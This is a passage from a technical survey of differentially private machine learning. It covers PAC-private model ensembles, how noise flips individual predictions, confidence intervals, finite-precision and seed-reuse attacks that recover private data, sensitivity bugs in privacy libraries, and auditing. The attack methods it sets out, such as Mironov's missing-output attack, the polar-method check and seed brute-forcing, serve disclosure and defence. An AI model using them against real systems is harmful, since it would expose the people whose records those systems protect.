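Once the budget is small, reducing it further barely changes accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 87.90% at a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ and 87.79% at 2⁻³². The drop is small because the noise at 2⁻¹⁶ already hides the real model's answer wherever the models disagree, while unanimous answers stay exact. Tasks on which the 128 models often disagree, such as CIFAR-100, lose the most accuracy.

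For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite 72.32% as the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 1. They also tested a differentially private vote with the same limit on membership guessing as their own method, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as the number of answers grew.

In a test of the limit, the attacker knew all 128 models and applied the best possible decision rule to the answers. After a million queries on records from the pool, the attacker was right 49.85% of the time at a budget of 2⁻³² and 64.86% at 2⁻¹⁶. At 2⁻¹², the attacker identified every member after about 600,000 queries. Better-chosen queries could raise the attacker's success rate, but not above the proven limit.

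The service must train 128 models and run all of them on every query. In return, the guarantee covers the whole training procedure, including any tuning on the secret subset, which developers of differentially private models often omit from their privacy accounting.

#### How the promise differs from differential privacy

Zhu and colleagues describe their 51.08% limit as "matching" ε = 0.04 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The two guarantees give the same limit on one attack, but they are not equivalent.

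Differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whereas the PAC guarantee is an average over the random choice of subset from one particular pool. Mutual information is also an average, so a low value can still allow rare but severe leaks. Revealing which of the 128 subsets is real would take ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats, so a total budget of 0.00023 would permit a mechanism that reveals the secret completely about once in 21,000 runs. The bound alone does not exclude such a mechanism, although the Gaussian noise in this service doesn't behave that way.

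The guarantee also protects less information than differential privacy does. It hides only which half of the pool trained the real model, and the attacker may know the entire pool. If the pool is a clinic's patient list, the guarantee does not hide whether a person is on the list. Under differential privacy, the noise would also have to account for removing that person from the pool. Releasing a unanimous answer without noise could then violate the definition, because the answer might not be unanimous without that person.

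#### From private answers back to weights

The budget for answers eventually runs out. To avoid this limit, Zhu and colleagues used the service to label 210,000 public images and trained a new model on the labels. Because this training is post-processing, they could publish the model's weights for unlimited use. The public images look different from CIFAR-10, and only 59% of their private labels were correct. A statistical test that uses only the noisy answers and the known noise level selected 40% of the images as reliably labeled, and more than 95% of those labels were correct.

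The published model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the private answers it was trained on, and membership guessing was limited to 50.49% accuracy. A differentially private model that started from weights trained on public ImageNet photographs has reached 94.7% at ε = 1. The new method needs no labels on the public images, but it needs a large public collection showing the same ten kinds of object. The published model's weights still have the PAC guarantee.

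#### Text

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extended the method to language models in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, treating each generated token as a new answer. They fine-tuned 128 versions of a small GPT-2 model on overlapping halves of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. For each token, a public model proposes 200 candidates and the 128 versions vote among them. The service adds noise when the versions disagree.

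At a budget of 2⁻³² per fragment, the service kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the private articles. The limit on the success rate of membership guessing was again 51.08% after a million fragments. The measured leak was about 17% of the budget because most votes were unanimous. A further comparison, at the same limit, was with PMixED, a differentially private method that mixes several fine-tuned models with a public one. The PAC service kept 98% of the gain available without noise, for totals of 100 to a million fragments. PMixED kept at most 56%, and 1% to 3% at a million.

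Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also planted test strings in the private text and forced some versions of the model to memorise them. The attacker could not tell whether the real model had seen a given string, so the guarantee held. But the service printed the string about equally often whether or not the real model had memorised it. When the versions disagree, the heavy noise can select a fragment that only the other versions voted for, and 64 of the 128 had trained on the string. If the string were a patient's address, hiding which versions had trained on it would not protect the patient, because readers would still see the address. Under differential privacy with a small ε, by contrast, a string the model would almost never produce without the patient's record must also be very rare with it.

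## How the noise changes individual predictions, 2018–2026

Adding noise to a classifier's weights can change the label it gives a person. For a linear classifier, such as the one in the running example, a short formula gives the probability of a change.

### When the noise flips a label

The noise shifts the exact score θ·x of an image x by a normal error with standard deviation σ‖x‖. The label flips when the shift is larger than the score and has the opposite sign, which happens with probability

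Φ(−|θ·x| / (σ‖x‖)).

With σ = 0.0149 and an image of length 1, the noise flips a score of 0.03 about 2% of the time and a score of 0.01 about 25% of the time. The table gives the flip probability for exactly calibrated noise at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Exact score | Predicted probability | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 47% | 25% | below 0.001% |
| 0.03 | 50.75% | 40% | 2.2% | below 0.001% |
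| 0.1 | 52.5% | 21% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.7% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The number of weights, d, does not appear in the formula. The length of the noise vector grows as σ√d, but only its component along x affects the score, and that component has standard deviation σ for any d.

The chance of a flip depends on the length of x. A record of length 1 with a score of 0.01 flips 25% of the time, while a record of length 0.1 with the same score almost never flips. Similar records also tend to flip together, because the shifts for two records of length 1 have correlation x·x′. A whole group of similar patients near the boundary can therefore end up on the wrong side.

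Raising λ shrinks the noise, since σ is proportional to 1/λ, but it also pulls the weights and scores towards zero. In a direction where the data contribute curvature h to the loss, the trained weight is roughly proportional to 1/(λ + h), so the ratio of score to noise is roughly proportional to λ/(λ + h). With h = 0.04, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.04 increases this factor from 0.2 to 0.5, which cuts a flip probability of 25% to about 5%. Once λ is far above h, scores and noise shrink at the same rate and the flip probability levels off. By then the penalty may have made the exact model much worse, as it did in the 2011 test on the Adult data.

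The share of people affected depends on how many scores lie near zero. If the scores ranged evenly from −1 to 1, the noise would flip about 0.6% of the labels at ε = 1 and 4.9% at ε = 0.1. Accuracy would fall by much less, because the exact model is right only slightly more than half the time close to the boundary. If the predicted probabilities are right, flipping the label of someone with a score of 0.03 lowers the chance that it is correct from 50.75% to 49.25%.

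### Decisions that depend on the draw

Many decisions can therefore change even when accuracy falls only slightly. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, measured this by training many models on the same data and changing only the privacy noise. They define disagreement for each person as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that give the positive label. It is 0 if all models agree and 1 if they split evenly. A flip probability of 2% gives a disagreement of about 0.08, and one of 25% gives 0.75.

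They proved the flip formula for output perturbation. They retrained models for objective perturbation and DP-SGD, which have no such formula. For objective perturbation, they used logistic regression on four small datasets, with δ = 0 and 5,000 models for each ε, enough to estimate one person's disagreement to within 0.08 with 95% probability. The table shows the average disagreement over the test records.

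| Prediction task | Training records | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2.5 | AUC at ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card approval | 489 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Skin disease | 268 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Choice of contraception | 1,104 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Malignant breast tumour | 622 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Without privacy noise, the logistic regression has a single best solution and the disagreement is zero.

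Disagreement between models varied widely from person to person. In the tumour data at ε = 2.5, half the patients had a disagreement of 0.04 or less, but a tenth had at least 0.84, meaning at least 30% of the models gave each of them the less common label. About 84% of the models recognised one 56-year-old patient's malignant tumour at ε = 2.5, but only 58% did at ε = 0.5. In the contraception data, people aged 16 to 30 had higher disagreement than those between 30 and 40. This gap narrowed at small ε, where nearly everyone's label was close to a coin toss.

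These datasets are tiny, and at ε = 0.5 the credit models had an AUC of 0.52, so they had learned almost nothing. Since σ falls as 1/n, a developer with 50,000 records would see far less disagreement. But low accuracy doesn't explain all of the disagreement. On synthetic data, Kulynych and colleagues found that disagreement still depended on ε among models of similar accuracy. Even among models within 0.01 of the best possible accuracy, disagreement could reach 0.8 for the most affected records. They also trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at ε ≈ 2.2. Their accuracy was 65.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, yet 5% of the test images had a disagreement of at least 0.81.

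### Effects on groups

Mangold and colleagues bounded how much the noise can change a model's accuracy on a group of people, and therefore the accuracy gaps between groups. Their bound uses each person's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A small change in the weights can flip the predicted label only if the margin is small. They proved that the accuracy on any group changes by at most the distance between the noisy and exact weights times the group's average of L/|margin|, where L is 2‖x‖ for linear models.

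The resulting limits are for logistic regression with output perturbation at ε = 1 and δ = 1/n², and each holds with 99% probability. The fairness measure in the table, equality of opportunity, compares the accuracy for men and women among people whose true label is the desirable one.

| Dataset | Training records | Largest change in equality of opportunity | Largest change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
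| celebA (photographs of faces) | 182,339 | 0.104 | 0.049 |
| folktables (US census) | 1,498,050 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |

They also drew 100 noisy models for each setting. The actual changes shrank as n and ε grew, as the theory predicts, and were well below the limits. At ε = 1 the limits are useful only with about 100,000 records or more. The models used λ = 1, a hundred times the value in the running example, which makes the noise much smaller.

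The flip formula shows one reason the bound from Mangold and colleagues is loose. The bound uses the full length of the noise vector, which brings in a factor of √d, as if all the noise pointed along each person's record. In the running example, this gives 0.42 instead of 0.0149.

Both studies find that noise generally affects people near the decision boundary most. Their results differ because group measures are averages. If the noise makes 20 correct labels wrong and 20 wrong labels correct within one group, the group's accuracy stays the same, although 40 people get a different decision. A small limit on group unfairness therefore does not prevent arbitrary decisions for many individuals.

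Which group loses the most accuracy depends on the data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) approximates private training as Gaussian noise on the final weights and argues that small groups suffer most, because the model learns them less reliably and separates their classes by smaller margins. Their accuracy can fall almost to zero. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) gives a case where the accuracy gap between groups narrows. One group's two classes lie close together but are both very compact. Without noise, the model separates them better than the other group's classes, but less noise is needed to make it confuse them. The gap narrows because the group that started with higher accuracy gets worse.

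### Why averaging many noisy models does not help

In ordinary training, a developer can make decisions less arbitrary by having several models vote, as *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) proposes for models trained under fairness constraints. With privacy noise, each extra model is another release from the same data and adds to the total privacy loss.

If the developer publishes 20 noisy copies of the weights under the same overall ε and δ, each copy needs √20 times as much noise. Averaging the copies brings σ back to 0.0149, so a score of 0.01 still flips 25% of the time. A majority vote does worse because it ignores how far each score is from zero, and with many copies the flip probability rises to about 30%. With δ = 0 the ε values add up, so each copy needs 20 times the noise, and the average is √20 times as noisy as a single release.

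Averaging does not weaken the privacy guarantee only when it uses outputs that the guarantee already covers. The usual ε for DP-SGD covers every intermediate model, so a developer can average the last few hundred models of one run without increasing ε.

Training several private models and keeping the most accurate one is tempting, but it also uses up privacy budget. In CIFAR-10 tests with 500 random seeds, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that accuracy often varied much more under DP-SGD than under ordinary training, by 5.57% against 3.61% in one comparison. Reporting results from a lucky seed, which the paper calls "seed hacking", can therefore make a weak method look good.

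Retraining thousands of times on private data and then publishing each person's disagreement would also leak information, and Kulynych and colleagues leave a private way of reporting it as an open problem. For output perturbation, however, users can estimate the uncertainty themselves. They know σ and the noisy score, so the range

noisy score ± 1.96·σ‖x‖

contains the exact score for 95% of noise draws. If the noisy score of an image of length 1 is 0.02, the range runs from −0.009 to 0.049, and a careful user would treat the label as undecided. This is post-processing and costs no privacy.

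### Confidence intervals for the weights

Researchers often want to interpret the weights, for example to learn whether a blood value helps to predict a disease. A weight is uncertain even without privacy noise, because another sample of patients would have given a different value. A confidence interval for a noisy weight has to account for both sampling error and the added noise.

Wang, Kifer and Lee (2018), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked this out for output and objective perturbation. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. For output perturbation with Gaussian noise, the error of the released weights has the covariance matrix

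U = σ²I + (1/n)·H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective and Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single records. The 95% interval for weight j is the released value ± 1.96·√Uⱼⱼ.

In the running example, a weight whose direction has h = 0.04 has a total curvature of 0.05. If the model fits the data well, the gradient variance in that direction is also about 0.04, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of √(0.04/50,000)/0.05 ≈ 0.018. Adding the privacy noise, with σ = 0.0149, raises the standard deviation to about 0.023. A nominal 95% interval that ignored the noise would be based on 0.018 and would contain the true weight only about 87% of the time.

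H and Σ depend on the private data, so Wang and colleagues release noisy versions of both and divide the budget into three parts. They tested the intervals by treating each dataset as the whole population and drawing 1,000 samples from it. On Adult, with 30,162 records, up to ten features and a total budget equivalent to ε ≈ 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the 95% intervals for logistic regression contained the true weight 95.6% to 97.4% of the time. Coverage reached 99.85% on KDDCup99, so those intervals were wider than necessary. The true weight here is the one that training with the same penalty would find on unlimited data, so the intervals do not correct for the penalty shrinking weights towards zero.

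With δ = 0, objective perturbation gave shorter intervals than output perturbation. With Gaussian noise on the weights, output perturbation mostly gave the shorter intervals, partly because objective perturbation kept its original noise. The intervals for output perturbation barely changed in length as the number of features grew, as expected from the formula for U.

#### Noise on averages of the data

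In *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families*, Asiaee and Pal add the noise to an average of the data and compute the parameter from the noisy average. For a model with one parameter, the variance of the estimate is approximately

1/(nI) + σ²/I²,

where I is now the Fisher information, which for these models is the rate at which the expected average changes with the parameter. The first term is the sampling error. In the second, dividing by I converts an error in the average into an error in the parameter.

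In a test on the mean of 1,000 normally distributed records, 95% intervals based on this formula contained the true value 95.0% of the time at ε = 0.1. When synthetic records were generated from the noisy estimate and analysed as if they were real, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 14.6% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 83.1% at ε = 10. Generating more synthetic records lowered coverage further, because the intervals became narrower while the error from the privacy noise stayed the same.

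Intervals that correctly account for the noise do not recover the information lost to it. At ε = 1, a test that accounted for the noise detected a difference of 0.1 in 48% of trials, compared with 87% without privacy. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) applies the same approach to noisy counts and finds that privacy has its largest effect where inference was already difficult.

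The variance formula is an approximation for large samples and small noise. For a model of counts with 500 records and ε = 0.1, the intervals contained the true value only about 77% of the time. The model's Fisher information grows exponentially with the parameters, so large noise inflates its estimate on average and makes the intervals too narrow. Objective perturbation is also difficult to handle because its noise passes through training before it reaches the weights. *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) therefore uses simulations instead of a variance formula to build intervals for a logistic regression weight.

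## Finite-precision noise and audits of the guarantee, 2020–2026

The privacy proofs assume exact normal noise over all the real numbers, which computers cannot draw because they store each number in a fixed number of bits. The code can also contain mistakes, such as a wrong sensitivity. Either problem may leave people with far less privacy than the stated ε implies, and inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

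### Outputs that only one dataset can produce

Most scientific software stores numbers as doubles, which have 64 bits and about 16 significant digits. Neighbouring doubles are 2⁻⁵² apart between 1 and 2, and twice as far apart between 2 and 4. To draw noise, a program picks a random fraction and applies a formula to it. The formula never produces some doubles, so the possible noise values have gaps, and the gaps in the noisy output shift with the true value.

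Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, explained the danger of finite-precision noise using the example of noise that is always even. Suppose a count is either 7 or 8 and the noisy release is 12. The noise must have been 4, not 5, so the count was 8, and a larger noise scale would not hide it.

Real software behaves similarly. For Laplace noise of scale 3 and a true value of either 0 or 1, Mironov computed which double-precision numbers near 1.5 the program could return. It could return 1.5 + 2·2⁻⁵² only if the true value was 1, and 1.5 + 3·2⁻⁵² only if it was 0. A single output revealed the true value at least 35% of the time at scales up to 3, and almost 40% of the time at a scale of one million, where ε is nominally 10⁻⁶. Mironov used these missing outputs to recover a database of 18,000 records from PINQ, an early private query system,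 with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below 10⁻⁶.

Normal noise needs a different attack, because many programs produce normal draws in pairs. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, worked one out. In the polar method, a common way to draw normal noise, the program picks two random numbers x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, both multiples of 1/R for some large R. It computes r = x₁² + x₂², starts again if r is 0 or above 1, and returns

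s₁ = x₁√(−2 ln r / r) and s₂ = x₂√(−2 ln r / r).

Squaring and adding the two draws gives s₁² + s₂² = −2 ln r, and therefore

r = exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

Since x₁ and x₂ are multiples of 1/R, rR² must be a whole number. An attacker who suspects a particular dataset subtracts the exact output for that dataset from the release, divides by σ to get s₁ and s₂, and checks whether rR² is whole. Rounding makes the check inexact, so the attacker also tries neighbouring doubles and sometimes gets a wrong answer.

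Jin and colleagues attacked a private count protected by noise from three widely used sources. With noise from Go's generator, the attack reached a conclusion at least 76% of the time, and at least 99% of its conclusions were right. With NumPy and PyTorch, it reached a conclusion 1.7% to 92.8% of the time, depending on the settings, and at least 89% of its conclusions were right.

Jin and colleagues also attacked noisy gradients from Opacus, for a network with 26,010 parameters. The attacker had to distinguish a batch of images of the same digit from a copy of that batch with one image replaced by an image of a zero, and succeeded up to 92.56% of the time. When the batch was mixed and the replacement resembled the other images, the attack did no better than chance. Success rose as ε fell, because a smaller ε requires more noise, which pushes the outputs into ranges where doubles are sparser.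 The Opacus developers proposed a fix after Jin and colleagues reported the problem.

Output perturbation exposes its noise most directly because it adds one draw to each exact weight before release. This attack needs a single noisy gradient, but the final weights from DP-SGD mix the noise of thousands of steps. A server sees single noisy gradients in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in their updates.

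### Discrete Gaussian noise

Rounding the noise before adding it can still break the privacy guarantee. If the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³² and two neighbouring datasets give values 2⁻³³ apart, every output reveals which dataset produced it. Mironov's snapping mechanism for Laplace noise instead rounds the sum to a grid about as coarse as the noise and limits the result to a fixed range. This raises ε very slightly.

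In 2020 Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, avoided rounding errors by using integer noise. Their noise takes the integer value x with probability proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)). If f(D) is also an integer, every integer is a possible output for every dataset, so gaps in the set of possible outputs cannot reveal the data. The sampler uses only random bits and exact fractions.

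The guarantee is nearly identical to that of continuous noise. The discrete version satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with the same ρ. For a single integer Y drawn from the discrete distribution, the smallest valid δ is

Pr[Y > εσ²/Δ − Δ/2] − e^ε · Pr[Y > εσ²/Δ + Δ/2],

which is Balle and Wang's exact condition with the normal distribution replaced by the discrete one. The two values of δ almost coincide when σ is large and differ visibly when it is small. The variance of the discrete noise is at most σ².

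Model weights are not whole numbers, so the developer first has to round them to multiples of a small step h. Rounding moves each weight vector by up to h√d/2, so it can increase the distance between two neighbouring vectors by up to h√d. In the running example, with d = 784 and Δ = 0.004, a step of 10⁻⁴ could raise the sensitivity by 70%, and a step of 10⁻⁶ by 0.7%. The finer step needs more randomness, about 16 random bits per weight, because each draw then has thousands of likely outcomes.

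Kalinin and Pagh know of no tight privacy analysis for discrete noise combined with random batches, so DP-SGD needs somewhat more noise when the noise is discrete. Some programs draw discrete noise by repeating coin tosses, so larger values take longer to draw and the timing can leak information. Jin and colleagues timed the computation of a private sum with discrete Laplace noise and recovered the secret up to 99.65% of the time. This attack requires access to the running computation, for example on a shared cloud machine, so someone who only downloads the finished weights cannot carry it out.

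### The dithered Gaussian mechanism

Kalinin and Pagh's 2026 method rounds the noisy weight instead of the exact one. For each weight, the developer shifts a grid of points spaced ξ apart by a random offset γξ, with γ between 0 and 1. This offset, called the dither, is public and does not depend on the data. In principle, the mechanism adds continuous normal noise to the weight and releases the grid point nearest the result.

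Rounding to a public grid is post-processing, so the output has the same (ε, δ) as the continuous Gaussian mechanism. Rounding does not increase the sensitivity, and the existing accountants for random batches apply without change.

The program never generates the continuous noise. If w is the exact weight, it releases the grid point ξ(k + γ) with probability

Φ((ξ(k + γ + ½) − w)/σ) − Φ((ξ(k + γ − ½) − w)/σ),

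the chance that the noisy weight would land closest to that point. Suppose σ = 0.0149, ξ = 0.015 and γ = 0.2, so the grid contains 0.018, 0.033 and 0.048. An exact weight of 0.030 produces the output 0.033 with probability 37.8%. If changing one record moved the weight to 0.034, the probability would be 38.4%. The reachable outputs are the same in both cases, and only their probabilities differ.

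To pick k, the program draws random bits that narrow down a number between 0 and 1, and stops once every possible continuation leads to the same k. For most weights, double precision with a safety margin for rounding errors is enough to determine k. The program recomputes borderline cases in higher precision.

Averaged over the dither, rounding adds an error spread evenly between −ξ/2 and ξ/2, so the variance rises from σ² to σ² + ξ²/12. When ξ = σ, the standard deviation grows by 4%. In Kalinin and Pagh's tests on CIFAR-10 and film reviews, models trained with dithered noise were about as accurate as those trained with ordinary Gaussian noise.

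#### Randomness for a model the size of VaultGemma

With ξ = σ, each dithered draw needs fewer than three random bits in theory, whatever σ is. Kalinin and Pagh's program uses an average of 2 random bytes per weight, while the fastest discrete Gaussian program they found uses about 40.

The number of random bytes used per draw matters for large models. *VaultGemma* describes splitting each batch into 64 parts and adding separate noise to each. With a billion weights and 100,000 steps, this takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ draws, or 13 petabytes of randomness at 2 bytes per draw and 256 petabytes at 40. Adding noise once per step would cut both figures by a factor of 64. Output perturbation of the running example needs 784 draws, or about 1.6 kilobytes at 2 bytes per draw.

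### Seeds

Programs usually compute random numbers from a short starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. Researchers often publish their seeds so that others can reproduce their results. If a model's weights were released with noise added for privacy, anyone who has the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it to recover the exact weights.

A 32-bit seed is too short even if it is secret, because an attacker can try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values. In the running example, suppose the exact weight vector has length 1. For each seed, the attacker generates the noise vector Z and computes the component of the released weights along Z. The right seed gives about 0.42, the length of the noise. Wrong seeds give values scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the largest of 4.3 billion such values would be only about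 0.25. The attacker can therefore find the noise without knowing any of the data.

Reusing a seed is also dangerous. If a clinic publishes a model, adds one patient's record, retrains and publishes again with the same noise, subtracting one release from the other cancels the noise and reveals the exact effect of that record on the weights.

The remedy is a cryptographically secure generator, whose output an attacker cannot predict. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how diffprivlib, IBM's open-source library, can use one by default and switch to an ordinary generator when the developer supplies a seed. A developer who sets a seed to make tests repeatable should therefore remove it before the final run. In DP-SGD, the seed used to pick the batches must also stay secret.

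Secure randomness takes longer to generate. In Kalinin and Pagh's experiments with a batch size of 512, training was 3% to 7% slower with dithered noise from a secure generator than with ordinary noise. They cite an earlier test with batches of 32, in which secure noise slowed training by 74% to over 400%. Opacus has a "secure mode" that also reduces the floating-point leak, but Kalinin and Pagh regard it as a heuristic without a formal guarantee.

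### When the code gets the sensitivity wrong

Even perfectly sampled noise does not help if its scale is too small, which can happen when floating-point rounding multiplies the sensitivity of a sum. Mironov gave an early example in which a computer adds 2³⁰ and then 2³⁰ copies of −2⁻²³, and gets the correct total of 2³⁰ − 128. If the first number is raised by 1, the computed total is 2³⁰ + 1, because double-precision numbers just above 2³⁰ are 2⁻²² apart and each subtraction of 2⁻²³ rounds back to the same number. A change of 1 in the data therefore moves the result by 129.

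Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found that essentially all differential privacy libraries underestimated the sensitivity of sums because of finite-precision arithmetic. Integers can fail as badly as doubles. For example, a signed 32-bit total of 2,147,483,647 wraps around to −2,147,483,648 when one more record adds 1, so the sensitivity is over four billion instead of 1. Possible repairs include letting the noise wrap around in the same way, capping the number of records, and converting doubles to integers before adding them.

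The more a library understates the sensitivity, the weaker the actual privacy guarantee. If it does so by a factor of five, the true ratio μ = Δ/σ is five times its intended value, and the actual ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 6.2 instead of the stated 1.

Clipping is another common source of error. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues examined the code for backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips inside each layer of the network. Its reported accuracy on MNIST was 98.9% at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, far better than any earlier result. The code averaged the training loss over the batch, so each record's gradient had already been divided by the batch size B when it was clipped to length C. One record could still change the sum of the clipped gradients by C, but the code set the noise for a sensitivity of C/B, which made the noise 4,096 times too small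 with batches of 4,096.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes. They recommend checking that the total gradient of a batch of B records is never longer than B·s, where s is the stated sensitivity, a simple test that this code failed.

### How an audit works

An audit of the training procedure revealed the error. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit by attacking the procedure. If the lower limit is above the stated ε, the proof or the code is wrong.

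1. Choose a dataset and a record to plant in it.
2. Train many models with the planted record and many without it, each with fresh noise.
3. Run a membership inference attack for that record on every released model.
4. Compute the true positive rate (TPR), the share of models trained with the record that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of the other models that it flags.

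The definition's limit on error rates, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, then gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with a mislabelled digit that had a small checkerboard pattern in one corner, and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged a model if its loss on that image was below 2.64. It flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it.

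The raw rates would give ε ≥ 3.34, but they could be partly luck. Standard confidence limits put the true positive rate above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%, with an error probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The conversion is then

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) > 2.79.

At the stated ε of 0.21, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.274% could flag at most 0.34% of the models trained with the image.

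The auditors chose the image by testing 25 candidates on 1,000 models each, and chose the threshold of 2.64 on another 2,000 models. They discarded all of these models, because measuring the attack on the same models used to choose it would have overstated its success. About 1,000 models, or eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence.

#### Why the lower limit is often far too low

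The noise in that code was thousands of times too small, so the real ε was far above 2.79. The attack used only the loss on one image, which captures a small part of what the weights reveal.

The number of models also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. With 1,000 models on each side, even an attack that makes no errors shows only that the false positive rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This bound then cannot exceed about 5.8, even if the procedure adds no noise.

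The best possible attack on correct Gaussian noise also tends to give a low figure. Take exactly calibrated noise with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so that μ = 0.268. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack has a true positive rate of 1.98%, which converts to ε ≥ 0.68. The outputs that bring the limit up to 1 occur in fewer than two in 10,000 releases. If the auditor knows that the noise is Gaussian, a better conversion is available:

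μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

The same two rates then give μ = 0.268, and hence ε = 1.

For output perturbation, the auditor needs to train only two models, one for each dataset, and can redraw the noise as many times as needed. The result applies only to that pair of datasets, and the two models' weights before noise is added are usually closer together than the worst-case Δ. For deep networks, every trial requires a full training run, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) proposes auditing with a single run by planting many records at once.

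### Audits of software libraries

An auditor who can read the code can check for leaks without training thousands of models. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran each program once on a small dataset and recorded the inputs and outputs of every noise-adding step. They then ran it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers and forced each noise step to return its recorded output. Since the rest of the program should depend on the data only through those outputs, any other difference between the two runs is a leak. The method also measures how far the inputs to each noise step moved between the runs and compares that distance with the sensitivity declared in the code.

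The audit covered 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Several affect released models:

| Library | Error |
|---|---|
| diffprivlib, linear regression | Sets part of the noise from the lower limit of a feature and ignores the upper one, so the noise can be zero |
| diffprivlib, logistic regression | Reads the list of classes from the private labels, which reveals whether a rare class occurs |
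| SmartNoise, covariance matrix used for logistic regression | Clips the data, then computes the matrix from the unclipped data |
| Opacus, DP-SGD | Computes the expected batch size from the private number of records |

A synthetic data program from the company MOSTLY AI used ε twice on the same column but counted it once. Most of the libraries also mishandled infinite or undefined values in the data, and only Google's handled them correctly throughout. The audit found no violations in TensorFlow Privacy or in JAX Privacy, which supplied the clipping and noise code for VaultGemma.

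Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first error in each program, so the list is incomplete. Programs in which they found no errors may still contain some, because the method tests only particular pairs of datasets, and an error may appear only with an unusual record or in one run out of 10,000. An attack that fails on one planted record may also succeed on another, and differential privacy has to hold for every record.

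An audit also detects only the leaks that its attack can exploit. The attack of Tramèr and colleagues uses a model's loss on one image, so it would not detect that the last digits of the released weights reveal their values before noise was added, or that the developer published the seed.

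## What the noise should be calibrated to, 2024–2026

After training, an audit measures how often an attack succeeds. A developer can also set the highest tolerable success rate before training and calibrate the noise to it, without first choosing ε and δ. Several recent papers argue for this because an (ε, δ) pair is a poor description of an attacker's actual chance of success.

By convention, δ should be well below 1/n, but no rule sets its exact value. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* points out that whoever reports the guarantee can therefore choose a larger δ to get a smaller ε.

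### From attack success to σ

The best attack on a single Gaussian release measures the output along the line between the weights without a person's record and the weights with it. The ratio of the two densities rises steadily in that direction, so the attack flags the record whenever the output passes a threshold. In terms of the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), the limit from Gaussian differential privacy is

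TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where μ = Δ/σ.

A developer who wants to keep the TPR below a chosen level at a chosen FPR can solve this for the noise:

σ = Δ / (Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)).

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, give this formula and a second one for a limit on the attacker's overall accuracy. They measure accuracy by the advantage A, the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR. An attacker who starts from even odds is right with probability at most ½ + A/2, and the smallest σ that keeps the advantage below A is

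σ = Δ / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + A)/2)).

The usual, less direct route is to find an ε at which the general limit for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, meets the target, and then calibrate σ to that ε. The table compares the two routes at δ = 10⁻⁵, with exact calibration and Δ = 1. The last two columns give the highest TPR that the noise actually allows at an FPR of 1%.

| Target | σ through ε | σ directly | Real TPR, through ε | Real TPR, directly |
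|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at most 52.5% | 30.7 | 7.97 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy at most 75% | 3.43 | 0.74 | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| TPR at most 5% at an FPR of 1% | 2.42 | 1.47 | 2.8% | 5.0% |

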